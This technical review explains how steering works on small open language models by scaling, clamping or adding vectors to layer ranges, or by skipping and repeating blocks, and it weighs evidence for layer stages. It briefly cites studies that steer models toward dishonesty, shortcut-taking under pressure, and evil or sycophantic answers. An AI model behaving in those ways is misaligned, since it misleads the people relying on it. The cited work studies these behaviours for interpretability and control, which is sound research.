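# Steering a small language model by weighting its layer ranges: what such interventions can and cannot control

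## Transformer blocks, layer ranges and three ways to weight them

Given a piece of text, a transformer language model computes a score for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It does this through a series of blocks, also called layers, which share one design. Training sets the numbers inside the blocks, but anyone who has the model's files can change the computation as it runs, without retraining. They can scale what a range of blocks contributes, add a vector at chosen depths, or run some blocks twice and skip others.

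Researchers have used such interventions to make models' answers more honest, to raise accuracy on exam questions and to save computing time. Much of the interest in whole ranges of blocks comes from the idea that early, middle and late blocks do different jobs. If they do, a user might be able to adjust one kind of behaviour by changing the weight on, say, blocks 10 to 18, without affecting others. Finding a range that affects a behaviour is fairly easy, but showing that the range controls it is much harder.

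### One token through thirty-six blocks

One example is Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its model card lists 3.09 billion parameters and 36 blocks. About 2.77 billion of the parameters are outside the table that turns tokens into vectors, or roughly 77 million per block.

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary; Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the number of regular tokens at 151,643. Each token then picks out its own row in the table, the embedding, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Call this vector h₀. From here on the vector passes through block 0, block 1 and so on up to block 35, and each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token position by itself. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large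 Language Models?*, set out the arithmetic for the Qwen2.5 family. In slightly different letters, block l does this:

uₗ = Attentionₗ(RMSNorm(hₗ))

mₗ = MLPₗ(RMSNorm(hₗ + uₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ + mₗ

RMSNorm is a normalisation step: it brings the vector to a standard size before the attention or the MLP part works on it. The last line matters most here. A block never replaces the vector that comes in; it adds something to it. That addition is the block's write, fₗ(hₗ) = uₗ + mₗ, and after the last block the vector is the embedding plus all 36 writes:

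h₃₆ = h₀ + f₀(h₀) + f₁(h₁) + … + f₃₅(h₃₅)

The model then normalises the result once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The 3B model uses its embedding table as the output matrix.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream, a term that is still used, and described it as a channel through which all layers communicate. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure does not depend on those simplifications. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a general proposition that, in standard transformers that normalise before each part, components affect one another across layers and positions only through the stream. An edit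 to the stream at block 10 can therefore influence everything from there upward.

Removing f₂₀ from the sum also changes the later terms, because block 21 and every block after it compute their writes from a stream that contains f₂₀. The terms also interact in the last normalisation, where the scale factor depends on the whole sum. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) splits the logits into one share per write, but the split is exact only once that factor is known.

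### Scaling a write

The simplest way to weight a block is to multiply its write by a number, the gain:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + gₗ · fₗ(hₗ)

A gain of 1 leaves the model unchanged. A gain of 0.5 halves the write, 2 doubles it, and a negative gain flips its sign. Weighting a layer range means giving all its blocks the same gain, for instance 1.3 for blocks 10 to 18 and 1 everywhere else. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) instead froze all the model's weights and trained only the gains, one per block, starting from 1.

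A gain of 0 leaves the stream unchanged, so skipping a block is a special case of scaling. Sikdar's *LayerRoute* (2026) writes its skip as g · Block(h) + (1 − g) · h, with g either 0 or 1. This equals h + g · f(h), because Block(h) there means the full output h + f(h).

Some implementations run the whole block and scale its total write at the end. Others scale the attention write before it reaches the MLP, which changes the MLP's input and therefore its write. The two methods differ whenever the gain is neither 0 nor 1, so "gain 1.3 on blocks 10 to 18" can describe two slightly different models.

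Clamping holds the size of the write fixed instead of the multiplier. If c is the chosen size and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector, then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + c · fₗ(hₗ) / ‖fₗ(hₗ)‖

This is scaling again, with gain c / ‖fₗ(hₗ)‖. The model still determines the write's direction, and the experimenter sets only its length. A looser clamp sets a minimum and maximum length and changes only writes outside that range. Choosing c takes care because the stream's length changes with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured rapid growth in the stream's length from block to block in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model. Where that happens, a write of fixed length makes up a large part of the stream in early blocks and a small part in late ones.

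### Adding a direction

The second kind of intervention ignores the block's own write and puts something new into the stream:

hₗ → hₗ + aₗ · dₗ

Here dₗ is a steering vector, a direction that represents a property, and aₗ is the steering strength at depth l. The list of strengths is the depth schedule. If all but one of the strengths are zero, the schedule gives classic single-layer steering. Equal strengths give a flat schedule, and a bell-shaped schedule is strongest around a middle block.

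The directions usually come from contrasts. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, ran pairs of prompts through each model, one prompting honesty and one dishonesty, and recorded the stream at the last token at every block. They subtracted one recording from the other and took the main axis along which the differences varied, separately for each block. In code the intervention is small. *Under Pressure* (2026) attaches a function to a single layer of a Qwen3.5 model that adds a unit vector for "pressure", times plus or minus 4, to the stream at the last token, and then checks whether the model becomes likelier to pick a shortcut in a forced choice. (With four prompts, that was a pilot.)

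Adding a vector is more flexible than scaling by a gain, since the vector can point in any direction, while a gain can only stretch, shrink or reverse the block's output for the given prompt. Adding also requires setting far more numbers. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) count how many each method needs for GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, on a 19-token prompt with one edit per layer and token. Scaling takes 912 numbers, and adding takes 1,459,200.

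### Changing the path

Finally, one can leave every write alone and change which blocks run. Write Bₗ(h) = h + fₗ(h) for a complete block and let R be the range from block 10 to block 18, run in order. Then

h₁₉ = Rⁿ(h₁₀)

where n is the number of times the stream goes through the range: 1 in the ordinary model, 0 for a skip, 2 for a repeat.

Running a block twice is different from doubling its gain. For a single block, a gain of 2 gives h + 2f(h), whereas running the block twice gives h + f(h) + f(h + f(h)). The second pass starts from a stream that already includes the block's first output, so what it adds may be quite different. It also matters whether the path repeats a whole range or a single block. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) runs a whole range twice, so that block 18 feeds into block 10, an order that did not occur in training. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl,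 Gubri and colleagues, 2025) allows only single blocks to run twice in a row, which keeps the original order, and never skips more than two neighbouring blocks at once. Without such limits, even three options for each of 36 blocks give about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ possible paths.

### Fixed weights, chosen weights and experts

Gains, strengths and paths can stay the same for every prompt or vary with the input. The version of LayerDrop examined in *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) permanently removes one set of layers, chosen using statistics from training. *LayerRoute* decides for each input which blocks to run. It gives each of the 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a router with 897 parameters, which averages the stream over all tokens entering the block, computes a score from the average and runs the block if the score exceeds a threshold.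 In *Dr.LLM*, routers choose once per prompt whether to skip, run or repeat each block, and that choice applies to the whole answer. In one variant, Stoehr and colleagues compute a separate gain for each token from its activation. A clamp falls between fixed and input-dependent methods because its rule is the same for all prompts but the resulting gain varies.

The difference matters a lot for a study of control, because an experimenter can set fixed weights directly and observe how the behaviour changes. A router computes the weights from the model's own activations, so the experimenter controls only its training objective. Methods that use a router may also change other parts of the model. *LayerRoute* adds about 1.08 million trainable parameters to the attention parts of the blocks, so its results do not isolate the effect of skipping.

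The word "routing" has an older use in this field that is easy to confuse with layer routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) studies a model with 40 layers and 256 experts per layer. In each layer, a token goes through eight of those experts, plus one shared by all tokens. The router chooses only among experts within a layer, so every token still passes through all 40 layers, and the router is part of the model's architecture from the start. Layer routing decides whether a block runs at all, how often or with what weight, and is usually added to an already trained model that has no experts. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reasonably places both on one spectrum of methods that adapt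 the computation to the input, but experimental results for one are not evidence about the other.

### Why small open models

All these interventions need access to the stream while the model runs. Góral and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which works only on models whose weights are public. Companies that sell a model's answers through an interface do not normally let customers modify individual blocks.

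Smaller models need less memory and computing time, which matters when searching over layer ranges. Qwen Team released the Qwen2.5 models in a format that takes two bytes per parameter, so the 3B model takes up a little over 6 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary graphics card. *Under Pressure* used consumer Apple computers for models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. A stack of 36 blocks contains 666 different ranges of consecutive blocks. Trying ten gains for each makes 6,660 settings, and every setting has to run on a whole set of prompts. Heakl and colleagues needed 961,000 forward passes to collect 4,000 good paths. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a single sweep over the layers of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 48 hours with 100 gigabytes of graphics memory.

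*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) concluded that each model needs its own sweep to find the best layers for steering. They were about halfway up the stack in Qwen3.6-27B and at 29 to 40 per cent of the depth in Llama-3.3-70B. Block numbers do not carry over even within a model family. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 blocks and the larger Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so block 18 is halfway up the first and nearly two thirds of the way up the second.

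### When an effect counts as control

Intervening on almost any layer range changes a model's behaviour. When *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* skipped or repeated ranges of Qwen3-8B that straddle layer 6, accuracy on exam questions collapsed. But disrupting exam performance is not the same as controlling it. An effect counts as control only if the intended behaviour changes, it changes gradually with the setting, other behaviour stays the same, and the result holds on new prompts.

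Stoehr and colleagues offer workable versions of all four. One of their tasks states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. They call an intervention effective if the same set of gains makes "Berlin" the more likely answer at strength +1 and "Paris" the more likely answer at strength −1. This is stricter than requiring the output to change, because damage to the model could also make it drop an answer but would be unlikely to favor each answer in turn when the sign is flipped.

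Gains and steering strengths are continuous, so one can plot the behaviour against them. Skipping and repeating allow only whole values of n, although a user can also lengthen or shorten the range. Experiments must show whether the behaviour changes smoothly with a continuous setting. If a setting does nothing up to some point and then wrecks the text, it can serve at most as an on/off switch.

For other behaviour they compare the full list of next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. The measure is a little harsh, since the two answer tokens are on that list and a successful flip counts against itself. It is also narrow. Steady probabilities for one token do not guarantee coherence over a page of text, so work on longer answers has to check fluency and relevance separately. (Stoehr and colleagues also reward interventions that touch few places in the model. That helps with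 interpretation, but control can do without it.)

Strong results tend to weaken on new prompts. In GPT2-Small, the steering vectors that Stoehr and colleagues learned for the capitals task scored −0.06 on the training prompts (a score of 0 means that the answer flips every time). They scored −0.12 on unseen prompts with the same wording, which is still good, but −2.16 when the wording changed. Path searches can have a more basic problem. Heakl and colleagues point out that CoLa, an earlier method, searches for a good path through the blocks separately for each question and has access to the correct answer during the search. Such a search can prove that a better path exists, but it can't help with a question whose answer is unknown.

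## What scaling a block can change in principle

Raising the gain on block 20 of Qwen2.5-3B from 1 to 1.3 makes the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, f₂₀(h₂₀), 30 per cent longer. The stream after the block then differs by 0.3 · f₂₀(h₂₀), and this difference passes through the remaining 15 blocks to the logits. For small changes in the gain, one formula predicts how far a logit moves and shows why a gain can do much less than a steering vector.

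### The effect of a small change in gain

Let z be the logit of one token, or the difference between two logits. For a given prompt, the blocks above block l turn the stream hₗ₊₁ into z. The gradient ∇z lists how fast z changes with each number in hₗ₊₁. A gain of g adds (g − 1) · fₗ(hₗ) to the stream, so

Δz ≈ (g − 1) · ⟨fₗ(hₗ), ∇z⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. If the gain applies at every token of the prompt, the dot products are summed over all tokens. The gradient is computed through all later blocks, so it includes how those blocks respond to the change.

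This is a special case of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation with a different one. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component for a given pair of prompts, where the second prompt supplies the replacement activations. Scaling a block needs only one prompt, because the replacement is the block's own write times the gain g. *From What to How* (2025) applies the formula at gain 0 to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and estimates the effect of zeroing a component as its activation times the gradient.

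Both the write and the gradient depend on the prompt. If their dot product is 0.8 on one prompt and −0.5 on another, a gain of 1.3 raises z by about 0.24 on the first and lowers it by about 0.15 on the second. A fixed steering vector adds the same direction on every prompt, so only the gradient varies.

When all blocks in a range share a gain, their dot products add up. Blocks with opposite effects on z cancel, and a range can look irrelevant to a behaviour that several of its blocks influence strongly. With R ranges, each with its own gain, the change in any logit is a sum of R terms:

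Δz ≈ (g₁ − 1) · s₁ + (g₂ − 1) · s₂ + … + (g_R − 1) · s_R

Here sᵣ is the summed dot product for range r. Three gains can therefore meet at most three independent targets on one prompt, such as three differences between logits. To first order, those gains also determine the changes in all the other logits. The same three gains apply to every other prompt, each with its own values of s, so a range gain can control a behaviour only if the dot products have the same sign on nearly all the prompts that matter.

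The formula is a linear estimate, but real effects are nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the true effect minus the estimate and proposes a second-order correction. For a gain g, the second-order term grows with (g − 1)², so it is about 11 times as large at gain 2 as at gain 1.3. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error on test prompts, so measuring a few components exactly can correct most of the error. With only a few layer ranges, one can run the model at each gain of interest. The formula is more useful for screening all 36 blocks quickly.

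### A stream with two coordinates

In a very small example, one can follow every step. An early block writes (4, 0), a middle block writes (0, 3), and the embedding is zero. The first coordinate is the logit of token A and the second is the logit of token B. (The final normalisation would divide both by the same positive number, which cannot change the winner, so the example leaves it out.)

At middle gain 1 the state is (4, 3) and A wins. At gain 2 it is (4, 6) and B wins. Suppose a late block removes 70% of any excess in the second coordinate over its usual value of 3. At gain 2 it removes 2.1 of the excess of 3, so the state becomes (4, 3.9) and A wins again.

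| Middle gain | Without the late block | With the late block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3): A | (4, 3): A |
| 1.33 | (4, 4): tie | (4, 3.3): A |
| 2 | (4, 6): B | (4, 3.9): A |
| 2.5 | (4, 7.5): B | (4, 4.35): B |

The first-order formula gives the right answer here if the gradient includes the late block. Let z be B's logit minus A's, which is −1 at gain 1. Without the late block, the gradient is (−1, 1), its dot product with (0, 3) is 3, and B's logit equals A's at gain 1 + 1/3. With the late block, the gradient is (−1, 0.3), the dot product is 0.9, and the logits are equal only at gain 2.11. Someone who looked only at the middle block's write and the output matrix would wrongly predict that B wins at gain 2. The figure of 0.7 is invented, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found later layers that partly undo earlier writes in trained models.

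Suppose there is also a token C, whose logit is a third coordinate that neither block writes to. Whatever the two gains are, the state is (4g₁, 3g₂, 0), so C's logit stays at 0. C could still win if negative gains pushed both other logits below zero. Adding a steering vector of (0, 0, 7) makes C win directly.

In a real model this limit is weaker, because later blocks are nonlinear and compute their writes from the changed stream. For example, the late block could instead write five times the difference to the third coordinate whenever the second exceeds the first. At gain 1 it writes nothing and A wins. At gain 1.5 the state is (4, 4.5, 2.5) and B wins, and at gain 2 it is (4, 6, 10) and C wins. A gain can therefore reach a new direction, but the later block's weights determine which one, not the experimenter. The first-order formula misses this effect completely, because the slope of C's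 logit at gain 1 is zero. The answer also changes from A to B to C as the gain rises, which is awkward for anyone who wants a control that moves between only two behaviours.

### Scaling the stream and scaling the writes

One can also multiply the whole stream by a positive number c after some block, without scaling the individual writes. In most small open models, this sets the gains indirectly.

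The reason lies in the normalisation before each attention and MLP part. In the form that *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length and then multiplies by fixed numbers. Doubling the vector makes no difference to the result. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and one can ignore it here.) Let s be the stream that enters some attention or MLP part, and F(s) that part's write. With the stream multiplied by c, the write is still F(s), and

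c · s + F(s) = c · (s + F(s)/c)

Multiplying the residual stream by c after some block gives exactly the same logits as multiplying every later write by 1/c. Each later part of the model normalises its input, so the factor c doesn't affect what it writes. Adding that write to the scaled stream gives c times the stream of a model in which the write has gain 1/c. The final normalisation then removes c. For example, multiplying the stream by 1.25 after block 9 has the same effect as a gain of 0.8 on blocks 10 to 35.

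The equivalence is exact only if the gain scales the attention output before it reaches the MLP, because the derivation treats attention and the MLP one at a time.

This makes some experiments harder to interpret. Multiplying the embedding and all writes of blocks 0 to 9 by 1.25 gives the same model as applying a gain of 0.8 to all later blocks, so "stronger early blocks" and "weaker later blocks" describe the same intervention. If the embedding is not scaled, the two models differ only in the embedding's relative weight.

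Some designs rescale the stream from the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the sum of all writes so far by the square root of their number. Step by step, this amounts to a weighted sum in which the nth write wₙ gets a weight of 1/√n:

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + wₙ/√n

The stream keeps the direction of the plain sum, and only its length changes. This is meant to stop the numbers from growing too large at great depth.

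### Models that also normalise what a block writes

Not all models normalise in the same place. In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), Gemma 1 appears as a model with normalisation only on the inputs of the attention and MLP parts, and Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as models that normalise both inputs and outputs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write the second design as

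s → s + Norm(F(Norm(s)))

Scaling the stream by c is still equivalent here to scaling every later write by 1/c, provided that "write" means the output of the second normalisation, which is what the model adds to the stream. Normalising the input already makes F independent of the stream's length, and the second normalisation acts only on F's output.

The effect of a gain depends on where it is applied. Multiplying the raw output of Gemma 2's MLP by any positive gain has no effect, because the normalisation that follows divides the factor out. A negative gain only flips the sign. Code that works on Llama or Qwen by scaling the MLP's raw output could therefore give the same result at every positive gain on Gemma 2, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the layer has no influence.

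Gemma 4 also multiplies the entire stream by a learned number at the end of each block, as Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4* shows. By the same equivalence, this reweights everything that later blocks write, so an experimenter's gain acts on top of weights that training has already set.

In the equations of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs of its attention and MLP parts, not their inputs, although Kim and colleagues group it with Gemma 2. The MLP therefore receives the stream at its full length. Because the MLP is nonlinear, a longer input changes both the direction and the length of its output, and normalising the output corrects only the length. Scaling the stream in OLMo 2 is therefore a different intervention from scaling later writes. The attention part is less sensitive because OLMo 2 normalises its queries and keys, the vectors that decide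 which tokens attend to which, so scaling all tokens equally affects only the length of the attention output.

### Clamping as a gain that varies

Since a clamp at length k is a gain of k/‖fₗ(hₗ)‖, a clamp at 6 doubles a write of length 3 and halves a write of length 12. Putting this gain into the first-order formula gives

Δz ≈ (k − ‖fₗ‖) · ⟨fₗ/‖fₗ‖, ∇z⟩

The last factor depends only on the write's direction. For a fixed direction, the clamp pushes z one way on prompts where the write is shorter than k and the other way where it is longer. These effects can cancel across many prompts, leaving a mean change near zero even if most individual answers have moved.

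Unlike a fixed gain, a clamp therefore removes differences in the write's length between prompts. This helps if those differences are a nuisance, but if a short write means that the block has little to add on a prompt, the clamp amplifies that little to full strength. The clamp's gain also grows without limit as the write's length approaches zero, which is a good reason to prefer a clamp with a minimum and maximum gain.

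A clamp has less effect in Gemma 2 and its successors, because normalising the outputs already keeps the attention write and the MLP write near a fixed length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the normalised output as lying on or inside an ellipsoid, so its length can vary only as far as the learned scale factors differ between coordinates. The length of the block's total write still varies somewhat, because it depends on the angle between the attention and MLP writes.

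### Why the stream grows with depth

A gain or a steering vector changes the stream by some amount, and what later blocks receive depends on how large that amount is compared with the stream. Adding a write f to a stream h gives a new length of

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

If every write has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream, the stream's length after n writes is √n, or about 8.5 after the 72 attention and MLP writes of a 36-block model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) concludes that a further write needs a length of about √n to overwrite what the stream already contains.

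The residual stream's norm grows faster when the vectors that layers add to it point partly in its direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this alignment as natural, since each layer computes its vector from the stream. In the paper's comparisons, the norm in standard models reached up to 120 times that in models redesigned to avoid the growth.

Training seems to matter more than the initial design. Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters and measured their streams on 1,000 text samples. In models that normalised only inputs, the variance of the stream's entries rose roughly linearly with depth before training and exponentially after it. Growth stayed moderate in models that also normalised outputs. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* similarly proves that the typical size of an entry grows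 at most linearly with depth when a model normalises both, while models that normalise only inputs have no such bound.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that mean length rises about a hundredfold, from 9.26 to 941.86. It assigns the second number to layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, but that model has only 16 layers, so the figure may belong to another model. In GPT2-XL, length grows by about 4.5 per cent per block over much of the stack.

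Even at that slower rate, the stream's length grows by a factor of nearly 4 over 30 blocks. A steering vector of length 10, perpendicular to a stream of length 100, turns the stream by almost 6 degrees. Thirty blocks later the stream has a length of about 375, and adding the same vector there turns it by about 1.5 degrees. The blocks normalise their inputs, so only this change of direction reaches them. A flat depth schedule is therefore strongest, relative to the stream, in the early layers. Making aₗ proportional to the stream's length at layer l would give the vector the same relative weight at every depth.

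A vector added early starts as a larger share of the stream, but that share shrinks as later blocks add their outputs. If no block amplifies or removes the vector, by block 35 its share is as small as if it had been added at block 34. However, when the vector is added early, the blocks in between compute their outputs from a stream in which it is more prominent.

The relative weight also varies between tokens at the same depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a layer has no information about the length of the incoming stream, so its write can match that length only on average. Likewise, a steering vector of fixed length is too weak for tokens with a long stream and too strong for tokens with a short one.

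The same gain also changes the stream proportionally less in later blocks if writes grow more slowly than the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports this slower growth in Llama 3.1 70B and suggests that it happens because most training includes weight decay, a penalty that discourages the larger weights later layers would need to keep up. A small relative change can still matter in a late block, because few blocks remain to undo it and the write goes almost directly into the logits.

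### Editing before or after the MLP

Within a block, one can add a steering vector before or after the MLP, and the choice can determine whether the intervention works at all.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen use a gated MLP, which multiplies two versions of its input:

MLP(x) = D · (φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

D, G and U are matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts as a gate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out what happens when one adds a small vector δ to the input. To first order, the output changes by

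D · [(φ′(Gx) ⊙ Ux) ⊙ Gδ + φ(Gx) ⊙ Uδ]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The current input x appears in both terms. Where the gate and its slope are close to zero, the corresponding part of δ has almost no effect on the MLP's output, and which parts these are changes from prompt to prompt. A vector added after the MLP avoids all this and changes the output by exactly δ every time.

Adila and colleagues use this to compare steering with fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Fine-tuning can change D, an effect that a small edit before the MLP cannot generally reproduce. The simplest change to D is a gain on the MLP's write, which replaces D with g · D. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, add that the MLP's response to an earlier edit can never leave the set of directions that D can produce. This is true but probably not the main obstacle, because the inner layer of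 an MLP is usually several times wider than the stream, so D can normally produce every direction. It is harder to find a single δ that gives the desired change for all tokens, since each token opens different gates.

An edit δ to the attention write enters the residual stream directly and also changes the MLP's input. The total change to the stream is δ plus the resulting change in the MLP's output, which may cancel part of δ.

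A comparison of Llama and Gemma on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, shows how large the difference can be. The steering vector was the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the base model's at the same point, which was the most favourable vector available. Adding it before the MLP moved Llama's output towards the fine-tuned model's in many layers, most of all in the middle ones, but had little effect on Gemma after layer 0. Adding it after the MLP also had an effect in Gemma's middle layers, especially at the tokens that carry the answer.

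The two models use different functions for φ, but the terms that multiply Gδ and Uδ were of similar size in both, so the measurements do not support the idea that Gemma's gates block more of the signal. The cause is still unknown. One possible cause is the additional normalisation in later Gemma versions, which rescales anything added to the raw attention output.

A third option is to edit the stream after the whole block. Adding a constant vector there has the same effect as adding it to the MLP's output, because the order of addition does not matter. The two edits differ when the added vector depends on the current activation. An edit to the MLP's output can then use only that output, which made up 40 to 70 per cent of the block output's size in the Llama 3.2 model that Adila and colleagues examined. An edit after the block can also use the attention output and everything from earlier blocks.

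Adila and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer, added after every block, in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged over six benchmarks was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below that of full fine-tuning, and the vectors had at most 0.003 per cent as many parameters as the model. This is strong evidence for what added directions can do, but it does not isolate the effect of location, because the method edits all layers at once. The theory is also less reliable for edits as large as steering often needs, because it omits all terms that grow with the square of δ.

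## Evidence that early, middle and late layers do different work

Controlling one behaviour by weighting one layer range makes sense only if four assumptions hold. The model's layers must divide into stages that do different work. The boundaries between stages must fall at similar depths in other models, or a range found in one model will be of little use in another. A property must be controllable at the layers where a probe can read it. The effects of ranges must also be separable, so that a gain on blocks 10 to 18 has much the same effect whatever the gains on other blocks. Experiments support a loose division into stages but give much less support to the other three assumptions.

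### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how damage at a single depth affects a model by deleting one block at a time, equivalent to a gain of 0, and by swapping pairs of neighbouring blocks. The study covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, but the main deletion and swap results are for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models.

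Models with deleted or swapped blocks kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Most of the harm came from changes at the two ends of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first block ruined the predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in some models but not in GPT-2, while deleting or swapping middle blocks did little harm. In an earlier deletion test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely affected how well the model predicted text.

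Small differences still add up over a longer answer. If a damaged model agreed with the original on 95 per cent of tokens, and the disagreements were independent, the two would match for 20 tokens in a row only 36 per cent of the time.

Deleting a block shows how much the output depends on it when all the other blocks still run. A large effect can mean that the block computes something necessary for the answer, or that later blocks now receive a stream unlike any in training. Lad and colleagues suggest that both happen with the first block. They regard it as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network has no usable information about the current token. The collapse therefore reveals little about what blocks 1 to 5 do.

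Swapping tests something else. For blocks 10 and 11, the two orders give

normal: h + f₁₀(h) + f₁₁(h + f₁₀(h))

swapped: h + f₁₁(h) + f₁₀(h + f₁₁(h))

After a swap, both blocks still contribute output, and the only change is which block can use the other's output. Deleting a block removes both its output and the next block's response to that output, so we would expect swaps to do less harm. In the middle layers, they did. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning that their order does not matter. But this does not show that the two blocks do the same job, since unrelated jobs can also run in either order. Swapping neighbours also cannot show whether block 10 would work in position 25.

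Removing larger parts of the stack produces clearer differences. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports such an experiment on Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components (SSMs), which also carry information between tokens. Removing the SSMs from the early third of the layers lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 0.568 to 0.255, about what guessing would give, while removing them from the late third lowered it only to 0.538.

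The damage also depended on the task. Removing the late SSMs left a higher score on MMLU than removing the middle ones (0.538 against 0.454), but a lower score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.160 against 0.280). This reversal is better evidence that the layers do different work than a steady decline in damage with depth would be, because a general loss of quality should make the same removal worse on both tests. However, every GSM8K score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.02, which would fit a test of only 50 questions, and a gap on a test that small could be chance.

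Removing attention from the middle third of the layers reduced the GSM8K score to zero, while the MMLU score stayed at 0.441. The paper concludes that this attention is critical for mathematical reasoning. That may be right, but general damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because GSM8K requires a worked solution in which one error can make the final answer wrong, while MMLU only requires a choice among four options.

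*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on the middle layers, subtracted one layer's contribution from the inputs of later layers and examined how their updates changed. Removing internal layers disrupted later computation more than removing outer ones, which seems at first to contradict Lad and colleagues. Four additional models gave the same result. The influence persisted when a layer's contribution was removed only during prompt processing, so what these layers compute from the prompt still matters while the model generates its answer.

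Lad and colleagues measured the final prediction, while the follow-up measured what the blocks write along the way. A middle block can change what many later blocks write without changing the most likely token. An intervention on middle blocks may therefore look safe on a next-token test and still have wide effects.

### Four proposed stages

From deletions, swaps and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

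| Stage | Rough depth | Proposed work | Evidence besides deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join word fragments and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to the middle | Build features such as a word's meaning in context | Probe accuracy rises, but next-token predictions stay vague |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle | Turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
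| Residual sharpening | Last tenth or so | Suppress unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress tokens take over |

Evidence for the early stage comes from Pythia 2.8B, where one attention head in layer 2 links the last fragment of a long word to its first. For the next stage, the researchers trained probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and the probes were most accurate in the middle layers. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a given layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, its predictions were still vague.

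The evidence for the later stages comes largely from counts of two kinds of MLP neuron. Prediction neurons have output weights that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while those of suppression neurons lower them. Prediction neurons first appear around halfway through the network and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

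The boundary in the middle is the weakest part of the scheme. Deleting or swapping blocks does not reveal it, because this does little damage on either side of the midpoint. The logit lens and the neuron counts both rely on the output matrix, so they miss any prediction that a middle block writes in a form later blocks must translate first. Part of the apparent switch from features to predictions could therefore come from these methods rather than from the model.

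Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and acknowledge that several stages may occur within one layer. The averages may also hide differences between tokens. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration", and its abstract offers a hypothesis instead of the earlier abstract's framework.

### Where a prompt acts

A more direct way to look for useful ranges is to see which layers respond to an instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to give evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers, then compared the activations for the same answer tokens with and without the instruction.

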